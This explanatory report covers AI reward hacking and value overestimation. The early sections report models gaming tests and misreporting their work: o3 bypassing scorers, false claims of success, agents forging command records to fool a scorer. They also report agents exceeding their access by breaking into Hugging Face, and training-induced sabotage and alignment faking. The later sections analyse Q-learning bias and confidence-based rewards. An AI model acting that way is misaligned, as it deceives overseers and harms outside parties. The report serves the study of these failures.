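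o3's overall rate of reward hacking was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench as on HCAST, but a few tasks in each set accounted for every hack. METR found none in the 1,063 HCAST runs on other tasks. METR suspects that the scorer's visibility matters, because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. That made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to try. However, RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR used different software to connect the model to its tools, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

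The true rates may be higher, because both of METR's detection methods missed hacks. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run of the tasks where it had found cheating. HCAST tasks are pass-or-fail and don't produce suspiciously high scores, so there METR used another language model as a monitor to flag runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, both found the same two hacks, the score method found one that the monitor missed, and the monitor found two that the score method missed.

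Deciding what to count was also hard. METR left one RE-Bench task out of the totals because the model kept using prohibited operations, and nobody could tell whether it was cheating or had forgotten the instructions.

Unlike the boat, which had no concept of a race, o3 could recognise that its solutions were not what the user wanted. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its hacks were acceptable, so it didn't recognise every hack as unwanted.

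Instructions made little difference. On the model-training script, o3 planned a hack in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt. It did so in 19 of 20 when METR told it to use only methods the designer probably intended, in 16 when told not to cheat, and in 14 when told not to reward hack. It also planned a hack in 14 runs when the prompt described the work as a contribution to Alzheimer's research. With 20 runs per prompt, a difference of two or three runs could easily be chance, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour.

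That result may depend on how artificial the task looks. In *Reproducing METR’s RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, o3 hacked in all ten runs of the training task, according to a language-model judge. Clearer instructions did not reduce the hacking, but an instruction that described more of a situation cut the number to three. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance alone. METR raises the related possibility that a model might treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

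People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way o3 did. They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

METR's scores were not used to train o3, so strictly speaking the model was not earning reward in any of these runs. METR treats the cheating as evidence of what o3 learnt in training, where similar tricks presumably did earn reward.

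### A capability score that depends on the treatment of cheating

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil METR's estimate of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

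Suppose a model attempts a 30-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 40% if the tester discards the cheating runs. The model's horizon would appear to be longer than 30 hours only if cheating counted as success.

| How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
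|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, can underrate a model, since an agent that cheats might have been able to do the work without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. With those runs discarded, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

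METR accepts none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI, and from the general trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. Relying partly on the developer's evidence weakens the case for calling METR's check independent. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

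METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also catch something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learnt to avoid detection.

### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether learning to cheat on tests changes a model's behaviour in other ways. They told a model about ways to cheat, either through specially written training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which those methods would work.

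The model learnt to cheat, as the researchers expected. Their tests showed that it had also begun to do things the training had never rewarded, such as helping people with harmful aims, pretending to share its developers' goals, and sabotaging code for safety research. After ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on agent tasks.

In a method called *inoculation prompting*, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still learnt to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely did not appear. Their explanation is that a model with permission to cheat breaks no rule by cheating, so it does not learn to break rules more generally.

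The study is evidence that this spread can happen with realistic training tasks. It is weaker evidence of how often it happens, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them. Inoculation does not remove the cheating itself. Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research post that, in his experience, neither this method nor training a model's character has overcome the false claims of success he describes.

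### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and Greenblatt, who had spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

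The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", data that is supposed to be accessible only by exploiting the flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Many agents had tasks they could not solve because the flaw they had to exploit did not lead to the flag. On 8 July, some of them noticed traces of one another on an internal service they all used to install software, and began leaving messages there. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without exploiting anything.

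According to METR, the agents could then have got a perfect score by submitting those flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

The agents tried to replace the target software with easier versions, alter the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face, looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, and about 700 agents joined the attack on it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during that stage took part. METR also describes one agent that called the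 activity malicious and declined to take part.

Early on 12 July many runs ended at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July.

#### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had already reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

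METR's version fits the order of events better. By the time of the attack, the agents could already generate the flags, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them. Information about the scorer could have helped all of them, which also explains why agents with different tasks worked together. The two accounts may describe different stages, since OpenAI found that on 8 July agents were already asking one another for public material about the test exercises.

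METR's evidence has its own weaknesses. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the report marks any important omissions.

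The agents' attempts at concealment support METR's interpretation. They developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. All the false entries METR found were small trials. In their written reasoning, the agents discussed fooling the automatic scorer, not people, and they did not try to disguise that reasoning.

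#### Why it happened

OpenAI traces part of the cause to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page offered no way to do so. It changed the time by gaining control of the underlying system, and training rewarded this too. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that cheating and this kind of probing had both become more frequent as training went on.

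The unsolvable tasks then gave the agents a reason to keep looking. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to find the board. Some agents had learnt in training to cooperate through an official tool, and OpenAI believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels.

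Much of the behaviour in the incident had appeared before, although its scale may fit OpenAI's description of a rare and unexpected combination of circumstances. Agents had been leaving one another messages in training since May, and in late June agents on the same test took control of the internal software service. OpenAI's staff noticed unusual activity on 27 June and traced it to ExploitGym, but decided they did not need to stop the run.

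### What such models pursue

Language models act in situations that differ from their training, so predicting their behaviour depends on knowing what training has taught them to aim for. Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of what that is.

A model might pursue *reward itself*, or whatever score it expects a grader to give. The ExploitGym agents seem to have done this. They reasoned at length about what the scorer would check and gave up an easy route to the flag because they expected the scorer to reject it. Such a model would behave well wherever it expected a grader to notice bad behaviour, and could cheat elsewhere.

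Some agents wrecked their own chances by volunteering for experiments that could destroy their runs, so that other agents could learn how the test worked. An agent that wanted only its own score would have no reason to do this. However, METR found that other agents recruited some of these volunteers by arguing that the volunteers had already seen a forbidden flag and so had no score left to lose by helping.

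In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposes *apparent-success-seeking*, in which a model tries to look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. This covers cases with no obvious score to win. The models he used tended to skip the parts of a job that were difficult and hard to check, then produce long lists of everything they had done. In one case, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, saw it fail with errors, and reported only that the job was complete. He thinks the main cause is training on hard-to-check tasks, because graders of those tasks reward work that looks finished.

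Greenblatt doubts that most of the behaviour comes from a single aim, though the phrase suggests one. He suspects that much of it comes from learned habits that happened to do well in training, helped along by the model's rationalisations. Several observations fit this explanation better than a deliberate plan to deceive. For example, when he asked a model whether it had carried out all its instructions, it typically said at once that it had not, which is a poor strategy for a system trying to appear successful.

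In another example, from METR's tests of o3, the model often wrote code to read the answers to a programming-contest task from files that contained no answers. An agent that had examined the task carefully would not have tried this, but an agent whose training tasks had often included accessible answers might do so out of habit. METR therefore counted these attempts as reward hacking, while acknowledging that it is unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating.

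Habits should also depend heavily on the setting. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with models given the instructions and software that it uses in its products. In preliminary tests, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold. But a model that pursued reward could also behave this way if the instructions led it to expect closer supervision.

The evidence so far favours a mixture of habit and the pursuit of reward. Habit explains the pointless attempts and quick confessions, but it is a weaker explanation for several days of organised work on a scorer that the agents had never seen. Greenblatt's examples also come mainly from his own use of two Claude models on unusually hard tasks, and he admits that in many of them he cannot separate bad motives from limited ability. A better test would give a model a task that rewards an honest report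 of failure more than a convincing claim of success, and would say so in the instructions. A model pursuing reward should immediately switch to honest reports, while one acting from habit should often keep claiming success.

How developers should respond to cheating depends on whether the agent is pursuing reward or acting out of habit. Developers can have a second model watch for hacks during training and subtract reward whenever it finds one, but this teaches an agent that pursues reward to cheat where the monitor can't see. METR warns of this and notes that OpenAI had found models that responded to such training by cheating more subtly. METR would rather use the monitor to find the weakness in the scorer and then repair it, so that the hack is no longer rewarded. This should also help if the cause is habit, since training can't strengthen a habit that it doesn't reward.

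Repairing the scorer is much harder on tasks where no reliable scorer exists. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty. He expected them to persist on work that even human experts struggle to judge, including much AI safety research.

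## Certainty amplification in value estimates

Certainty amplification occurs when an agent expects scores it never gets and its expectations keep rising without new evidence. This can happen even when the reward measures the right thing. It differs from reward hacking, in which the agent usually gets the score it expects.

To apply the definition, we compare a system's confidence over time with the confidence its evidence justifies. The system is amplifying its certainty if its confidence rises by more than the evidence justifies. A single wrong belief or constant miscalibration does not qualify. For example, the office robot's estimate of 8 for the untested passage behind the print room is too high, but there is no amplification if the estimate stays at 8.

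An estimate can also be too high and still include a suitable margin of error. If the robot stored the value of the passage as "8, give or take 5", it could account for that uncertainty when comparing the passage with the corridor, whose value of 6 is well tested. A plain value estimate has no margin of error, so a higher estimate affects the robot's choice in the same way as greater certainty would.

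### Counting the same evidence twice

Certainty amplification does not require reinforcement learning. Imagine a system that is 60% sure of a claim, writes down its conclusion, and later reads the note as if it came from an independent source. Bayes' rule gives the update:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A confidence of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the system gives its own note a likelihood ratio of 1.5, its confidence rises each time it reads the note.

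| Times it has reread the note | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.38 | 77% |
| 3 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 4 | 7.59 | 88% |
| 5 | 11.39 | 92% |

Five independent witnesses of that quality would justify 92% confidence. But the note adds nothing to the evidence that produced it, so the correct ratio is 1 and the confidence should stay at 60%. If the system does this with a hundred such claims, about 60 will still be true, so a system that started out well calibrated ends up 32 points overconfident.

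### The highest of several guesses

Value estimates can also rise because Q-learning uses the highest estimate at the next state. For example, suppose a state has ten actions that are all worth exactly 0. If the agent's estimate for each action has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each estimate is right on average.

The highest of the ten is not. It falls below 0 only if all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases. More generally, the chance that all ten lie below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that one does. Setting this to a half gives Φ(x) = 0.933, so the highest estimate is above 1.50 half the time. Its average is slightly larger:

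E[max] = ∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. The best action has a true value of 0, so the 1.54 is all error, which researchers call *maximisation bias*. The bias would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

Other kinds of error produce the same effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove a lower bound on the overestimate when m actions have equal true value. If the errors sum to zero across the actions and their mean square is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, the bound is 1/3. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or come from any particular source.

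The overestimation bias shrinks when one action is clearly better than the others, because errors then rarely change which estimate is highest. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, expected this bias to cause more trouble in navigation than in games, because more of the moves in navigation are about equally good.

### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

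A single choice among ten actions gives a fixed error of 1.54. The error starts to grow when the agent bootstraps, because each inflated maximum becomes the target for the estimate of an earlier state.

To see how far this goes, let every action lead to another state with ten actions, and let every reward be 0. All true values are then 0. The agent stores the same value B for every action, but at each update fresh errors with standard deviation 1 disturb the ten values it reads at the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average target is

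0 + 0.9 × (B + 1.54)

The agent averages many such targets before it changes B. Starting from B = 0, the first round gives 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39. The second gives 0.9 × (1.39 + 1.54) = 2.63, and the third gives 3.76. After ten rounds B is about 9.0, and after fifty it is about 13.8. It stops rising when the target equals the stored value:

B = 0.9 × (B + 1.54), so 0.1 × B = 1.386 and B ≈ 13.9

The agent has never received a reward, yet it predicts a return of nearly 14 from every state. Bootstrapping has multiplied the original bias by γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 here. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier would be 99 and B would settle at about 152.

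This result depends on taking the maximum. If the agent bootstrapped from the average of the ten values, the errors would cancel and B would stay at 0. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a similar experiment, which added random noise with mean zero to the values used in each target. Q-learning settled above the true optimal values, while SARSA, which bootstraps from the actions its policy would take, was barely affected. However, SARSA learnt more slowly, which is a disadvantage of giving up the maximum.

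Theory supports the idea that positive and negative errors behave differently. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives a separate limit on how slowly each can shrink. The limit is tighter for negative errors because the maximum in the Q-learning update can amplify only positive ones. Lee calls this indirect evidence, since the errors in a given run need not differ as the limits do.

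Fresh noise at every update is a strong assumption. If the errors come only from random rewards and the agent keeps a separate entry for every action, more experience averages them out. For one such simple case, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the expected overestimate is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the noise in the rewards, k the number of actions and n the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves this lower bound. A neural network's errors may not shrink in the same way, because updating its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others.

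Those shifts can create their own feedback loop. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) studies this loop in the Atari game Alien, using a network with shared layers and a separate output for each action. When an action earns a reward, the update also raises that action's value in similar states, including the next one. The maximum over the next state's action values then tends to select the same action, and its raised value feeds back into the first estimate. The paper found that the agent strongly tended to repeat its previous action, and it attributes this bias to the feedback loop rather than to the maximum alone.

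### Robots, roulette and Atari

Thrun and Schwartz worked out in 1993 when overestimation should make learning fail. In their analysis, reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ makes states further from the goal worth less, so the agent can reach the goal by moving to states with higher values. If overestimation adds an error of c to each update before discounting, the value one step back becomes γ(1 + c). Once this exceeds 1, the state further from the goal has a higher value than the nearer one. With five equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, c is 0.2, so Thrun and Schwartz expect failure in the worst case at any discount factor above about 0.83.

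Long tasks need very accurate estimates. In the worst-case analysis, a 60-step path with five possible actions at each step requires errors below 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal. Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their best method failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

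*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses roulette to show how much Q-learning can overestimate values. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with no further wins or losses. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 updates of each action with a discount factor of 0.95.

The estimates differed by only four cents, which a few lucky numbers cannot explain. Each bet returned the agent to the same table, so each bet's estimate included the same inflated maximum. The learning rate then made the error fade very slowly, because in this version the nth update moves an estimate only 1/n of the way to its target. Even if every payout after the hundredth update had been exactly average, the inflated value would have fallen by only about 30% by the hundred-thousandth update. A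 learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60, still far above the true values.

Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two sets of estimates, each learnt from different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. An action that looks best in the first set because of a lucky error is no more likely than the others to be overrated in the second. In the example with ten worthless actions, the average target is therefore 0 and no overestimate builds up.

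This *double estimator* can instead give values that are too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same unit errors as before. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. The better action has the higher estimate in the first set only 76% of the time, so the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76, which is 0.24 below the best action's value. However, 0.76 is exactly the average true value of the actions chosen using the first set.

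van Hasselt and colleagues then tested whether the bias mattered in a large system. DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and had learnt to play many Atari games from the screen alone. They compared its predictions with the discounted returns that its finished policies earned, and found overestimates in all 49 games they tested.

DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, called the *target network*, to stop its targets from changing at every step. In *Double DQN*, the current network picks the action and the target network estimates its value. The scores in the table are scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score.

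| Game | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 233% | 617% |
| Asterix | 70% | 180% |
| Centipede | 63% | 21% |
| **Median of 49 games** | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| **Mean of 49 games** | 241.1% | 330.3% |

The comparison changed only the target, and its other settings had been tuned for DQN, so it is good evidence that reducing the bias helped. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores also fell as its value estimates rose sharply. But the benefit was uneven, since scores fell in Centipede with the new target, and in Pong DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. The harm comes from errors that differ between actions and states, because raising every value by the same amount does not change the ranking of actions.

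Some algorithms deliberately raise their estimates for actions the agent has rarely tried, so that it will explore them. This bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. The roulette agent, by contrast, had tried every bet 100,000 times and still overrated them all. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe this kind of error as "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty", which is close to what certainty amplification means here.

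### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that can act while it learns can partly correct its overestimates, because trying an overrated action lowers that action's estimated value. *Offline* (or batch) reinforcement learning prevents this correction because the agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. It is usually used when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous.

The office robot's record might cover a thousand evenings on which it always took the corridor. The passage's estimate stays at 8, so each pass over the record pulls the hall's estimate further above its correct value of 5.4. If each pass moves the hall's estimate a tenth of the way to its target, as before, the estimate reaches about 6.98 after twenty passes. The robot has only reread the same record, without making any new trips, which is very similar to the system that rereads its own note.

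The passage's own estimate may also rise. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so raising the value of one input can raise the values of similar inputs. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) warns that an overestimated value can raise itself in this way, and calls this a "vicious loop".

The network's value estimates are also most likely to be wrong for actions missing from the record. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the errors in these estimates may vary much more, and that larger errors make the maximum more biased. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the first is estimated exactly, while the estimate for the second, untried action has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The higher of the two estimates then averages about 0.4σ, which is a bias of 2 when σ = 5. Training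 on these inflated targets also distorts the estimates for recorded actions.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, isolated the effect of learning without being able to act. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data from a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. One agent controlled the robot and collected the data, while the other only learnt from it. The collecting agent's value estimates were stable, but the other agent's diverged and it performed much worse in every trial. Only the collecting agent could act on its mistaken estimates and learn from the results.

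Better data did not solve the problem. When Fujimoto and colleagues gave an agent a million steps recorded from a trained expert, it soon chose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn. An expert's record contains few examples of bad actions turning out badly, so the agent learns little from it about which actions to avoid. A large and varied record also led to unstable estimates.

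Another possible fix is to give more weight to recorded steps that resemble what the new policy would do. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) explains that this isn't enough, because no weighting can recover an action missing from the record.

### Planning inside a learned model

Some agents learn to predict what the world will do next, then simulate many plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted return. The noise now comes from errors in the learned model, and the search takes the maximum. If all plans are equally good and their prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best-looking of ten plans is overrated by 1.54 on average. This rises to 3.24 with a thousand plans and 4.86 with a million. The agent predicts a higher return the more plans it searches, even though it has no new data.

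Real searches are less extreme because many plans share most of their steps, so their errors are not independent, and because a longer search also finds plans that really are better. By the same formula as regressional Goodhart, half of the rise in predicted return is real if true quality and error vary by the same amount. But longer plans are more likely to contain errors. A model that predicts each step correctly 98% of the time gets all of a 50-step plan right only about 36% of the time, and the search favours plans whose errors raise their predicted return.

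For example, the office robot's model may have learnt about floors only from flat corridors. It then predicts that the robot can drive over the step near the dock, and the planner picks that route because it is the shortest. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. It resembles reward hacking because strong optimisation exploits an error, but the error is in the robot's own predictions, so the robot falls off the step and never gets the reward it predicted. An agent that survives such a failure can correct its model, but one that plans from a fixed dataset has no chance to do so before it is put to use.

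Designers can limit the damage by keeping plans short and replanning after each real step. Short plans reduce the agent's foresight unless it adds a value estimate at the end of each one, and that estimate may have the bias described above. Designers can also train several models and penalise plans on which the models disagree, but this fails if all the models make the same mistake.

### The optimiser's curse

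People who choose between investments have the same problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even when value estimates are unbiased, a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate will on average get less than estimated, a shortfall they call *disappointment*.

Smith and Winkler's original figures were too low because of an error in their simulation, and they published new ones in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The table is for three options whose estimates have errors with standard deviation 1.

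| Gap between the options' true values | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment, original | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

A decision-maker can therefore choose well and still overestimate the outcome. A single choice leads to only one disappointment, so the curse alone is not certainty amplification. Q-learning, however, repeats the choice at every update and uses the inflated estimate in the next update.

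Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge, trusting noisy estimates less. With bell-curve errors, the rule is the formula for regressional Goodhart with a prior mean added:

revised value = prior mean + [Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))] × (estimate − prior mean)

If routes in the office are typically worth 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the passage's estimate of 8 has a standard deviation of 3, the passage's revised value is 5 + 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 5.3. The corridor's estimate of 6 comes from hundreds of trips, so its error might have a standard deviation of 0.1. Its revised value is then 5.99, so the robot now takes the corridor.

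This is the cleanest remedy, but it needs a prior and a measure of the error in each estimate, which a standard Q-learning agent doesn't have. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay that recommends the method, also asked how to choose the prior. A poor prior replaces one error with another. And if every option has the same prior and the same amount of noise, the correction lowers expectations but never changes which option is chosen.

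### Ensembles and deliberate pessimism

An *ensemble* is a group of value estimates for the same actions, usually from separate networks. The agent can average them, which reduces the noise before it takes the maximum. It can also take the lowest estimate for each action and choose the action with the highest result. The table applies both methods to the ten worthless actions, assuming independent errors.

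| Estimates per action | Bias after averaging | Bias after taking the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.77 | about 0 |
| 8 | 0.54 | −0.55 |

Averaging the estimates removes the bias slowly, while taking the lowest can overcorrect and underestimate the value. Four estimates is the right number in this example, but that number would change with a different number of actions or unequal true values, and a designer seldom knows enough to calculate it. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews both approaches and later methods for correcting the underestimation that double estimators introduce.

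Ensembles also take more computing, and their errors are rarely independent. Eight networks that learn from the same thousand evenings may all overrate the passage for the same reason, in which case averaging their estimates or taking the lowest would not help much.

*Pessimism* goes further by lowering the value of actions with little evidence behind them. *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Conservative Q-Learning, which adds a penalty during training to prevent overestimates. A simpler method subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate. The estimate for the passage then drops from 8 to 5 and the estimate for the corridor drops from 6 to 5.9, so the robot takes the corridor.

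If the passage is really a good shortcut worth 8, the robot loses 2 every time it avoids it, and an agent that only learns offline will never find this out. Pessimism also relies on a reasonable estimate of uncertainty. If a network estimates the passage's error at 0.5 when it is really 3, the penalised value is 7.5 and the robot drives in.

Fujimoto and colleagues took a related approach, restricting the agent to actions similar to those in its data. For simple problems in which actions have predictable results, they proved their method does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, from any recorded state. The agent can still improve by combining good parts of different recordings, but it cannot discover an action that nobody tried.

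### Tests of the remedies since 2025

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Double DQN's second set of estimates is only an older copy of the first, so the two share many errors. Their method, also called Deep Double Q-learning, instead trains both sets, with each learning from the other. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47.

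They also varied how much the two sets shared. In the main version, the sets share most of one network. Giving each set its own network reduced the estimates much further, often to below the true values. Giving each set its own store of experience, so that no recorded step trained both, lowered the estimates again. This supports the view that shared errors cause much of the remaining bias.

Even Double Q-learning, the original double estimator, may not remove all overestimation. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) tested it on a textbook problem where one choice looks attractive only because of noise. The best policy would make that choice 5% of the time, purely through random exploration. After settling, Double Q-learning still made it slightly more often than that. The paper's own method reached 5%, but the researchers had carefully tuned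 it for the test, and the problem is tiny.

More accurate value estimates do not guarantee a better agent. In an earlier test in a small maze, Van Hasselt found that Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, although its value estimates were about as inaccurate. In the Atari tests, the version with shared layers beat Double DQN's typical score by 31%, while the version with separate networks beat it by 23% despite overestimating less. Adding separate stores of experience to the separate networks made performance substantially worse. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can help or hurt depending on the situation, and that methods for reducing it can make learning harder. A developer who needs reliable value estimates, for instance to decide when a robot should stop and ask for help, may therefore have to accept lower scores.

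## Training a model on its own confidence

A language model can become more confident without new evidence, even if it learns only from finished answers and so has no value estimates for bootstrapping to inflate. This happens most directly when developers use the model's confidence as the reward. For each problem, the model writes several answers. A program scores each answer by how sure the model seems, without checking whether the answer is right, and training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

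Developers train a model on its own confidence because correct answers are hard to obtain. An ordinary verifiable reward needs a known answer or a set of tests for every training problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that reliable answers become harder to get as models approach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. A model's confidence is very easy to measure, and confident answers are more often right than unconfident ones.

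### How the rewards work

The simplest version is a majority vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their method *test-time reinforcement learning*, because the model trains on the questions in the test itself, without their answers. It writes 64 answers to each question, and a program extracts the final result from each and finds the most common one. The program keeps 32 of the answers for training, and each of them earns

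r = 1 if its result matches the most common one, otherwise 0

The policy update then proceeds as if the most common result were the known answer.

*Entropy minimisation* works on single tokens instead. The entropy of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is:

H = −Σ p · log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the model is split evenly between two tokens, H is 0.69 nats. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and at complete certainty it is 0. The reward for an answer of n tokens is minus the average entropy:

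r = −(1/n) · Σ Hₜ

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two other versions, both from Agarwal and colleagues in 2025. One lowers entropy through ordinary fine-tuning. The other leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output probabilities as it generates text.

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a score called *self-certainty*. This is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability, and the model's own distribution p:

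r = (1/n) · Σ KL(U‖pₜ)

With only two possible tokens, self-certainty is 0 for an even split, 0.51 for a split of 90% and 10%, and 1.61 for 99% and 1%. It has no upper limit, whereas entropy cannot fall below 0. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long answers.

Intuitor doesn't use the raw score. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and each answer gets the weight

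(its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

The update uses these weights in place of the plain difference from the average reward, with the usual KL penalty.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question with probability 0.6 and the right answer otherwise. In a vote among nine samples, the wrong answer wins if it appears at least five times:

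P(wrong majority) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.73

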